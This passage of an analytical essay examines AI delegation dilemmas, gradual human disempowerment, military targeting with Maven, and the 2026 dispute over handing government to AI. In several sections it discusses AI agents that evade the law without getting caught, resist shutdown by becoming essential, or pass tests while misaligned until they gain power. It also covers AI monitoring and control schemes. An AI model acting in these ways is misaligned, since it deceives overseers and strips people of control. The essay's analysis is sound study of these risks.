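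Competition could be that reason. Suppose two firms use AI to prepare tax returns for 100 customers. Each return costs $80 to prepare, and having a person check the AI's work costs another $5. Both firms add $15 of profit, so they charge $100 for a checked return and $95 for an unchecked one. Customers cannot tell checked returns from unchecked ones, so they go to the cheaper firm, or divide evenly if the prices are equal. Mistakes in unchecked returns raise insurance premiums for the whole trade, and each unchecked return costs each firm $3 in higher premiums.

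If both firms check, each has 50 customers at $15 each and makes $750. If only firm A stops checking, it wins all 100 customers and makes $1,500, less $300 for the higher premiums, which leaves $1,200. Firm B has no customers but still pays the extra $300. If both stop, each makes $750 less the $300, or $450.

| | Firm B checks | Firm B stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A checks** | A earns $750, B earns $750 | A loses $300, B earns $1,200 |
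| **Firm A stops checking** | A earns $1,200, B loses $300 | A earns $450, B earns $450 |

Firm A earns more by stopping its checks, whatever firm B does. It earns $1,200 instead of $750 if B checks, and $450 instead of losing $300 if B doesn't. The same is true of B, so both stop and earn $450 each, although each would earn $750 if both checked. For the two firms together, $5 spent on checking prevents $6 of losses. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

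A rule can change the result. Suppose a regulator discovers one unchecked return in ten and fines the firm $60 for it. The average fine is then $6 per unchecked return, more than the $5 the firm saves. A firm that stops checking has to charge $101 and loses its customers to a rival that charges $100. If B checks, A earns $750 by checking and nothing by stopping. If B stops, A earns $1,500 by checking and $450 by stopping. Both firms will therefore check, purely out of self-interest.

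The same rule might fail if it came too late. After ten years without human checkers, the firms might have to train new ones, which might raise the cost of checking from $5 to $12. A checked return would sell for $107 and an unchecked one, including the average fine, for $101. The regulator could still restore checking with a fine of more than $120, if it still had inspectors who could recognise a mistake.

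The two firms might also keep checking without a regulator if they expected to compete for many years. A firm that stopped checking would gain $450 in the first year. If its rival then stopped too, the first firm would lose $300 in every later year and be worse off by the third. But each firm would need to notice if the other stopped, which is much harder in a trade with hundreds of firms.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) finds the same structure among people who use AI. Each user can check the AI's output or delegate, passing it on unchecked. Hila ranks the four outcomes for a user from best to worst, without giving them numbers: delegating while others check, everyone checking, everyone delegating, and checking while others delegate. When users delegate, errors spread and fewer people can spot them, so what people tell one another becomes less reliable for everyone.

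Hila also explains why people might keep delegating after the results get worse. In a formula adapted from the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies, a user's benefit from a method with *n* users is

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the advantage gained from each additional person who works the same way. Suppose that quality per unit of effort falls from 10 to 8 because of unnoticed errors, while the advantage of doing what everyone else does rises from 1 to 5. The total rises from 11 to 13, so nobody has a reason to go back.

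Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in" but does not consider it the only likely outcome. Some people want to understand their work or dislike trusting what they have not checked, and they may keep checking even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Audits, penalties and disclosure rules can make checking worthwhile for others, as the fine does for the two firms. The dilemma is therefore a good reason to expect too little checking where nobody intervenes, but it doesn't show that people cannot intervene.

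### Selection among AI systems

In the tax example, competition affects what managers do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that it will also shape the AI systems they use. Natural selection occurs, even without genes, wherever individuals vary, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions because companies adapt them for different purposes, build new versions from old ones, and copy those that perform best.

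Hendrycks worries about which variants of AI agents will spread. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent that made itself essential to a power grid would also be harder to switch off. Supervision would weaken too, because a company that had found nothing to correct for months would save money by checking less. Hendrycks calls the successful agents "selfish", meaning only that they spread their own kind at the expense of others, as cuckoos do, whether or not they intend to.

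Even a small advantage could let unscrupulous AI agents become the majority. Suppose that 1 percent of agents are unscrupulous and that in each generation companies copy them 10 percent more often than the rest. They would be in the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if companies replaced their agents every month. But if fines made companies copy them 10 percent less often than the rest, the unscrupulous agents would gradually die out. Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, which can be a good trait, as when people bred dogs for obedience. The danger is greatest where buyers can see an agent's profits but not how it made them. Hendrycks accepts that countries and companies could prevent this kind of selection, though only with unprecedented coordination.

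In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) sees some merit in the argument but doubts that AI development has enough of the usual ingredients of natural selection, such as large populations, a steady supply of new variation, and death. This is a good objection if selection acts on the leading models, since a few companies make them and decide which to release. It is weaker for agents built on those models, because thousands of businesses can each adapt the same model and copy whatever works.

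### Instrumental succession

Estep proposes another route, which does not require the AI to be selfish. The argument from instrumental convergence assumes an AI with a fixed final goal, but Estep points out that current language models take on the goals of whoever uses them. Their makers, however, already pursue most of the intermediate goals that an AI with a fixed goal would be expected to have. They protect the AI from theft and interference, stop rivals from copying it, improve it, and obtain money, chips and energy for it. As the AI becomes more capable, they delegate more of this work to it. Estep calls this transfer "instrumental succession" and compares it to a car with controls for both a human driver and a computer. The computer learns from everything the driver does and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer work.

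The first half of this account would fit any valuable product, so it isn't by itself a sign that humans are losing control. A brewery also guards its recipe, enlarges its buildings and sues its imitators. Unlike other products, though, an AI might one day do its makers' work itself. It might guard the computers it runs on, choose the experiments and design its successor, while the staff forgot how to do these jobs. Estep thinks that in a dispute about shutting it down, such an AI might believe its own judgment was better than its controllers'. The controllers might not want to shut it down if important infrastructure depended on it.

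Estep does not think succession is necessarily bad and recommends that humans protect themselves by merging with AI. A company could also decide which jobs it will never delegate, such as control over shutdown, and keep enough trained people to do them. This would be expensive, and because of the delegation dilemma, companies would probably be reluctant to do it alone.

### How much people delegated in 2026

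AI companies give the clearest figures on delegation because they use their own products heavily. Estep cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) gives a later figure from a securities filing. These figures measure labour rather than authority, since Claude could write most of the code while people still decide what it should do.

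Another of Anthropic's estimates comes closer to measuring authority. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading work means doing more than carrying out instructions. But people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The estimate also covers a single company whose staff are unusually willing and able to use AI, so it is weak evidence of what is happening in hospitals or ministries.

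None of these figures shows whether the supervisors could still take over the work. A company could find out by planting errors in Claude's work and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by having teams work without Claude for a month. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for whole societies, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, which indicates whether people can still understand them.

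*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of disempowerment for one person who relies on an AI adviser. The index is what the person could have achieved without an adviser minus what they can now expect to achieve, judged by the goals they had at the start. If someone could have reached 60 on some scale alone but can now expect only 50, the index is 10. In the model, people can keep their goals and still lose the power to reach them by their own choices. Good results from a benevolent adviser lower the index, so they could partly hide a loss of independence.

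### Maven and the war in Iran

The most serious example of delegation in 2026 comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

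Palantir disputes any fault and says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

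So people formally made the decisions, but it is harder to establish whether they exercised any judgment. At a thousand targets a day, a single officer would have had 86 seconds for each one and no time to investigate anything. But a hundred officers working in parallel around the clock could have spent almost two and a half hours on each target. The pace alone therefore does not show that approval was a formality. The mistake does not show this either, because officers who relied on the same outdated intelligence could have chosen the school without any AI.

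Better evidence would include how long the officers spent on each target, how many of Maven's suggestions they rejected, and whether the people who approved the strike ever saw the warnings. Officers who rejected one suggestion in five were probably using their judgment, but a rejection rate of one in a thousand would mean that either the system was extremely accurate or the officers had largely stopped checking it.

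Commanders could have stopped using Maven, so even in the worst case its authority was delegated. But they might become less able to stop using such systems. An army that chose targets more slowly than its enemy could lose, so it has a much stronger reason than a tax firm to stop checking the AI's work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that military control could shrink in steps too small to notice until people had already given up their authority. It recommends research into how to detect this loss early and into which kinds of judgment people still exercise better than AI.

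### From many small losses to a total one

Delegation on this scale is still far from a total loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an argument for existential catastrophe must explain how people would permanently lose their remaining options.

Humans could lose control because society collapses. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligence with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived destroys it. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where several problems make one another harder to solve. In this scenario, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before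 2025.

Electricity grids show how small losses can suddenly become a large one. Imagine ten power stations that each supply 85 units and can supply at most 100. If one fails, the other nine can make up the loss by supplying about 94 each, but they no longer have enough spare capacity to cover a second failure. If a second fails, the remaining eight would need to supply about 106 each, so they overload and the whole grid goes down. Kasirzadeh thinks societies have similar thresholds but does not try to estimate them, so the theory cannot be used to judge how close the danger is.

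AI would not rule a collapsed society, since the machines would probably fail too. But collapse and gradual disempowerment can make each other worse. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, the probability of a particular disaster leading to an existential catastrophe is *p*(1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of the disaster and *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss. If *p* is 0.1 and *Q* is 0.8, this probability is 2 percent. If people become so dependent on AI that *Q* falls to 0.5, it rises to 5 percent, even though the disaster is no more likely.

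Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out most of what societies do when a technology harms them. Jedlička argues that in their scenarios each loss leads to the next and meets almost no resistance. People have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on AI, and some opponents have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička expects larger conflicts between people whose living depends on AI and people it has harmed. Fear of superintelligence might even provoke a political upheaval that stopped anyone from building it, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

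The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, but mainly to explain why AI would make them ineffective. But they are right that resistance needs leverage. The Luddites failed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Industrial workers later won much more through unions and elections, partly because factories could not run without them. If AI removed that leverage, future protesters might be in a weaker position than the Luddites, who did not face automated police.

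*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose their leverage too. They move their experts from long-term problems to the most visible crisis, and they let AI make more decisions because human deliberation is slow. Eventually they have so little expertise left that rebuilding it would take more than they are willing to commit. In Sahoo's simulation, this point comes after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have formal rights to contest AI decisions. The simulation is weak evidence because the point of no recovery is one of its assumptions. The process is still plausible, and Sahoo's remedies, such as protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people make certain decisions, would interrupt it.

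A simple model can show what Jedlička and the defenders disagree about. Let *H* again be human influence, from 0 to 1, and suppose that delegation removes an amount *d* every year. Resistance restores some of it. People need a grievance to resist, which grows as they lose influence, and they need the means to resist, which shrink. Multiplying the two gives

yearly change in *H* = 0.3 × *H* × (1 − *H*) − *d*.

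Resistance is strongest when *H* is 0.5, where it restores 0.075 a year. If *d* is 0.07, influence falls from 1 to about 0.63 and stays there, because resistance then restores as much as delegation removes. If *d* is only slightly higher, at 0.08, delegation always removes more than resistance restores, and influence falls to zero. People might not recognise this decline in time, because influence would take more than thirty years to fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

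The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the model gives defenders a mechanism by which small yearly losses can become a complete one without a takeover. It also supports Jedlička's objection, because the losses can stop well short of disaster. The strikes and political movements Jedlička describes suggest that resistance is stronger than 0.3 implies, but automated policing and the loss of workers' bargaining power are reasons to expect it to weaken over time. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that people who escaped earlier technological traps may not escape one set by machines cleverer than they are.

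Treating humanity as a single group also hides differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect any state that keeps people in jobs AI could do better to lose out to its competitors. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so one of them might preserve human institutions that others could later copy. China's ruling party has a strong interest in keeping control of any system powerful enough to govern, but a weaker interest in continuing to depend on its citizens. It could therefore resist rule by AI and still use AI to disempower most of the population.

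## The proposal to hand government to a benevolent AI

In a handover, people would deliberately choose to be governed by AI systems they believed to be aligned, because they expected to be better off. Gradual disempowerment involves no such decision. In November 2026 the idea of a handover caused a public quarrel among the heads of the leading AI companies, all of whom said they opposed it.

Handover differs from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives the example of Ginevra Lily Davis, an essayist who calls humans "an intermediary step" and suggests that they might fulfil their purpose by creating their successors. If an AI killed everyone and built a splendid civilization of machines, a successionist could be satisfied, but a supporter of handover would consider the outcome a catastrophe. Supporters of handover want what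 is good for people and think that AI rulers might serve them better than human ones.

Scott Alexander, who argued with Pinker about the risk of extinction, defended this position in *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He finds handover plausible and complains that some critics treat people like him as sympathisers with the successionists, whose aim is what AI safety research exists to prevent.

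### Government as a service

Alexander thinks handing government to an AI seems strange mainly to people with a nationalist idea of the state, in which a government expresses the life of a people and its leader ought to be one of them. He prefers a liberal idea, in which the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals by providing services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. He writes that every utopia includes robot servants, and that a president is supposed to be a public servant. He argues that cities would eventually let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

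This is a good reply to anyone whose only objection is that a ruler should be human, but it is less convincing as an account of government. A city can see when its rubbish company has left bags in the street, and it can hire another. If the first company refuses to give up the depot, the city can call the police. A government commands the police, so its citizens need some other way to dismiss it. Legislators also decide what government should aim for, including how much to redistribute and how much privacy to give up for safety. People disagree about these aims, and greater efficiency can't settle the disagreement.

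### From loyal soldiers to an AI god

The essay works through several forms of handover, from the weakest to the strongest. In the weakest, which Alexander calls "Kemalist AI", AI soldiers would be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. The name apparently refers to the Turkish army, which long considered itself the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. Alexander proposes this because an aspiring tyrant now needs the support of workers and soldiers, but AI could replace both. Dividing the command of an AI army would not help much, because those who shared it, such as the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could rule together as an oligarchy. Requiring 51 percent of voters to approve each order with a private cryptographic key might work, but Alexander doubts that anyone will set up such a system.

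Alexander accepts that this is already a handover, because the government would ultimately rest on the values of machines. He compares it to the present dependence on human soldiers, "just more final". This is the most cautious of his proposals, because the power to refuse orders is narrower than the power to give them. But whoever trained the soldiers and decided what loyalty to democracy means would have much of the power that the proposal is meant to take from officials. The Turkish precedent is also worrying, since the army removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the name of protecting the republic.

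In the next proposal, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment allows an AI to run for president. Alexander imagines an election between four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI. This Claude cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, consults people wiser than it is, and has policies closer to the voter's own than any rival's are. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama were evidently not looking for a president who resembled them, and that if they were looking for competence and good character, they should vote for the AI. He expects readers to object that the AI must have some hidden flaw, and asks whether they have to be so cynical.

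The thought experiment shows whether someone objects to a machine ruler simply because it is a machine. But real voters could not assume that the candidate was perfectly aligned, and their doubts would be a reason to vote against it. The proposal also undermines the previous one, in which AI soldiers loyal to democracy could restrain a corrupt human president. An AI president might share its faults with soldiers trained in a similar way, and they could then fail to restrain it when restraint was needed.

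Alexander's "Parliament of Angels" would give every citizen an AI representative. Elected politicians may be corrupt or out of touch, but voters who decide directly seldom have time to study the laws. He gives the example of a California ballot proposal with a name like the End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to the homeless and hides $10 billion for an interest group at the bottom. A citizen could train a representative by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite political commentator and a few points of disagreement. The AI would then vote as the citizen would if they were cleverer and better informed and had spent thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's AI. The citizen could always override it and vote in person.

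That right to override means the representatives' authority is still delegated, at least in form. But to use it well, enough citizens would have to notice that a law was bad, and they might not if the law came out of millions of negotiations that no person had followed.

The strongest proposal is titled "God". Teslo believes that Alexander favours it, and quotes Alexander's argument that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, they might as well ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Such an AI would be fully supreme, with no representatives, elections or human commanders above it. The arguments for the weaker proposals do not establish this one. For example, a person might trust AI soldiers to refuse to join a coup without wanting them to choose humanity's future.

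### Whether handover is good and whether it is unavoidable

The essay opens with a conversation in San Francisco, where Teslo had moved three weeks before writing it. An employee of a big AI company said he did not prefer permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. But he said people could no longer stop superintelligence, and once it existed, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He was more afraid that everyone would die than that an AI would rule. Teslo was struck by how casually he said this, and found that many people in the city considered a benevolent AI ruler one of the better outcomes.

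The employee predicted that someone will build superintelligence whatever people now do, and that if it exists, it will govern. Neither prediction implies that AI rule would be good, and he did not say that it would. Alexander's essay is mainly about that question, and a reader could accept everything in it and still think that people are free to decline AI rule.

People easily confuse the claim that an outcome is inevitable with the claim that it is good, since it is comforting to believe that whatever is bound to happen is for the best. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes a shift of this kind in Matthew Barnett's writing. In 2023, according to Kulveit, Barnett described a scenario as very bad and suggested ways people might prevent it, such as using AI to improve forecasting and cooperation. By 2025 Barnett and his co-authors were presenting it as inevitable, good and worth bringing about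 faster, without mentioning the earlier ideas. Kulveit admits to having missed many of Barnett's posts in between, which may contain his reasons, but a change of mind about whether an outcome is desirable does not make it more likely.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, said in a lecture at Harvard in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI runs companies and governments. He called this the "silent consensus" and said that people share it because they feel this future is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture and written in a personal capacity, Ball describes how the competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment could bring this future about, with owners taking their "hands off the wheel" once human managers only slowed their companies down.

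Ball rejects the consensus partly because its predictions have so far been wrong. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that if believers had heard five or ten years ago what AI could do now, they would have expected far more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. This is a fair point about how fast AI is changing society, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because companies may need years to reorganize around a new technology. Ball concedes that he may be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies start to defeat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

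### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 that ends in a handover to AI. Plan A, also known as *AI 2040*, describes each year until 2040, assuming that the United States makes only good choices and that all other countries behave realistically, including by trying to thwart it. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, calls it a wish list, not a prediction, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He hopes it will set a minimum standard, so that voters can ask any politician with another policy where that policy leads and whether the result would be better.

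In the scenario, the US government realizes in the late 2020s that it can't slow AI development alone, because China would carry on. The two countries therefore agree on joint regulation designed so that neither has to trust the other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They find the existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The authors estimate that customer records and other methods would locate 98.5 percent of all chips.
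3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Some of the monitoring technology would take another one or two years to develop.

Development then continues at a moderate pace, and authority passes to AI systems by 2040. Teslo considers this the most concrete account of handover available. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a sceptical commentary, describes the same scenario as ending with people having "gods as servants" and starting to spread to nearby galaxies. That description is hard to reconcile with a handover of authority. If people could dismiss these servants, they would still hold final authority, and if they could not, "servant" would only describe how the AI systems behaved, and people could not make them go on behaving that way.

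Alexander gives several reasons why the two countries could not simply wait. Treaties fail. The New START agreement on nuclear weapons broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous AI, making an agreement impossible to verify. China might also secretly use the missing 1.5 percent of chips to develop a military AI, but the authors calculate that this would take more than a decade to give it a decisive advantage. As a rough check, work that would take all the world's chips two months would take 1.5 percent of them about eleven years, though better algorithms would shorten that.

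Plan A is evidence against the lab employee's fatalism, at least about what informed people consider possible, because it holds that two governments could control the pace of AI development if they chose to. But after a decade or two, those governments would have to act even if they were still unsure whether the AI was aligned, because the agreement that gave them time might be about to collapse.

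### The dispute among the AI companies

The companies' quarrel grew in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early in the month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On November 18 he told The New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

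Wang said that the whole industry would have to act very differently to keep people in charge, but did not say how. Common Dreams reported a complaint from Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, that Wang had not offered to slow Meta's own work or asked the government to intervene.

On November 25 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives elsewhere were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's summary, some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, and a spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

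Amodei responded with a flat denial, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted that they were right, but argued that even if they were, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". It is a direct answer to Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection, though Amodei did not mention him.

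Amodei also distinguished governing from doing tasks. An AI that drives a car, designs a drug or writes a program from beginning to end does not rule anyone. He supports much of this automation but wants limits on some of it, particularly AI that builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he accused other companies of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human agency while selling the same kinds of automation. His rivals have a commercial motive, since Axios's sources said they feared that talk of ceding control would increase the political backlash against AI. Anthropic also had reasons to deny the story, having sold shares to the public the week before.

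Not everyone believed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites Amodei's late 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around, and his February 2026 remark that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* adds an old internal slide by Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan about the company's vision for a better world, which mentions a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders of the company have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety support handover,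 and that the share is higher in the AI companies.

None of this shows that Amodei was lying. The 2024 remark was a prediction, and people often predict things they oppose. The remark about safety-critical cases could refer to automated tasks, such as driving, in which the AI makes fewer fatal mistakes. The slide is stronger evidence that someone senior had considered the idea, but Kaplan made it several years ago and it is phrased as a question. Axios's report and Amodei's denial can both be true, because a chief executive need not share a view common among the staff. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher at Anthropic, also publicly disavowed the silent consensus.

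In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

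OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. A perplexity of 8 means that the model predicts as well as if it had narrowed each next word to eight equally likely candidates, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it measures only prediction. Better tools, more copies or more practice at acting in the world could make a model much more dangerous without improving its text prediction. The limits would also work only if every leading company observed them. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models for safety reasons in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were equally careful.

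Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has described how people might keep control permanently. Developers would use AI systems to monitor one another, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep any of them from becoming able to endanger the world. He does not expect this to succeed on the present path, because capabilities are growing too fast. Someone would have to limit how quickly AI improves, and he has no good method for choosing or enforcing that limit.

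The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this typical of the whole industry. He argues that the companies know how unpopular handover is but have nothing better, so they improve their safety methods step by step and hope. Every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or would soon fall apart, he says. He has not proved that no stable plan could exist, but his criticism does expose a gap in the statements by Altman, Amodei and Wang, who are much clearer about the outcome they reject than about how humans would keep governing machines far cleverer than themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with only half of what Teslo's lab employee said. He accepts that superintelligence would probably end up in charge, but thinks people could still decide not to build it.

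### Verifying that the AI is aligned

All Alexander's proposals depend on people knowing that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker raises a similar doubt about Plan A, which would slow development so that researchers could work on alignment first. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers never had a general theory of why aeroplanes crash but found particular faults, such as metal fatigue, and introduced inspections. On this view, researchers can't learn how to make a much stronger AI safe before they have one to test, but they can expect to fix its faults as they appear.

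Alexander answers with a story in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. Decker falls into Hell, where demons enslave him. They are mostly less intelligent than he is and extremely slow, but he has no hope of fighting them. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. Pleased with his work, about ten thousand demons decide to make some ten million copies of him and his friends and give the copies superhuman strength. Decker asks one demon whether it fears a revolt, and it is not worried.

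The demons have fixed every fault they could see, but they have learned nothing about what Decker would do if he were stronger than they are. The story is a good answer to Decker, but it is also a serious problem for handover, because voters considering an AI president would be in the demons' position. They would see a perfect record before the election whether the AI was aligned or was misaligned and waiting to take office.

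Some invented numbers show how little such a record might be worth. Suppose that voters begin 90 percent confident that an AI is aligned. An aligned AI always passes their tests, while a misaligned one behaves well enough to pass 95 percent of the time. After it passes, the probability that it is aligned is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.905.

The tests have raised researchers' confidence in the AI by half a percentage point. To reach 99.9 percent, they would need tests that a misaligned AI passed less than 1 percent of the time. Repeating the same tests would not help if the AI could recognize them. Researchers would need a different kind of evidence, for example from a reliable method of identifying an AI's aims from its internal workings. Even 99.9 percent may be too low for an irreversible decision that affects everyone.

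### Who would have to agree

Alexander's AI president would at least need an election. Amending the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose the change and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. That is a demanding form of consent, but only Americans have a say in it, and a superintelligent president would affect everyone else too. Plan A has a similar difficulty, because the United States and China together contain only about a fifth of the world's population, and Chinese citizens could not vote their government out for agreeing to it.

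Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that people may reasonably let machines make particular decisions for them, as when a patient chooses a robot surgeon, but that this does not entitle a few technologists to make that choice for everyone, permanently. On this view, a legitimate process would first ask the public whether to build such an AI at all, and companies that invite comments on its values have skipped the main question. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public, so a fair vote today would probably reject it.

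Opinion could change if AI made people much richer. In an essay for The New York Times, which the Bulgarian site Taralej published as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the columnist Ezra Klein imagines a red button. If Americans press it, China becomes so advanced that they can barely understand what it is doing, and they permanently lose their own power. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and lives of luxury without work. Klein then replaces China with AI. Anyone who would refuse the bargain with China evidently values control as well as comfort. Alexander could answer that the refusal is only nationalism, or that Americans would distrust China's aims, whereas the AI is assumed to be aligned. Only the second answer would satisfy someone who wants control for its own sake, and only if that person could be sure the AI was aligned.

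A vote would also be hard to keep fair. AI systems have already out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A superintelligent candidate, or the company that owned it, could argue its case to each voter individually. Organizers might forbid this, but voters would then have to decide without hearing from the candidate that understood the decision best.

### Whether a trial period could be real

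One compromise is to let an AI govern for a few years, as a president does, and then decide whether to keep it. This would be a real trial only if people could end it against the AI's wishes. Besides a clause in the constitution, that would require people to count the votes, command the soldiers who enforce the result, and know how to run the ministries afterwards. If AI systems did all of that, people could remove the AI only if those systems cooperated. Klein's bargain excludes a trial because people who have given up control have no means of taking it back.

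In a safer trial, a single city might let an AI run its government for four years while the national government kept human police, judges and engineers outside the AI's control. Some human officials could keep doing the same work in parallel to maintain their skills. The AI's powers would lapse unless residents voted to renew them, and the city could practise governing without the AI for a week each year. Such a trial could reveal a good deal about competence, such as whether the buses ran on time and whether residents felt that officials listened to them.

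Such a trial would reveal much less about whether the AI could be trusted with supreme power. An AI that the national government could switch off would have a reason to behave well, whatever its aims. The only way to remove that reason is to give the AI power that people cannot take back, which would end the trial. Successful trials could justify delegating more authority to AI systems in revocable steps, but no trial can test in advance what an AI would do with authority that people cannot revoke.

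## Whether benevolent AI rule would still be subjugation

Suppose people hand final authority to an AI that is aligned, and everyone lives longer and better than before. Whether they would still be subjugated depends mainly on what freedom is, and political philosophers have two competing accounts of it.

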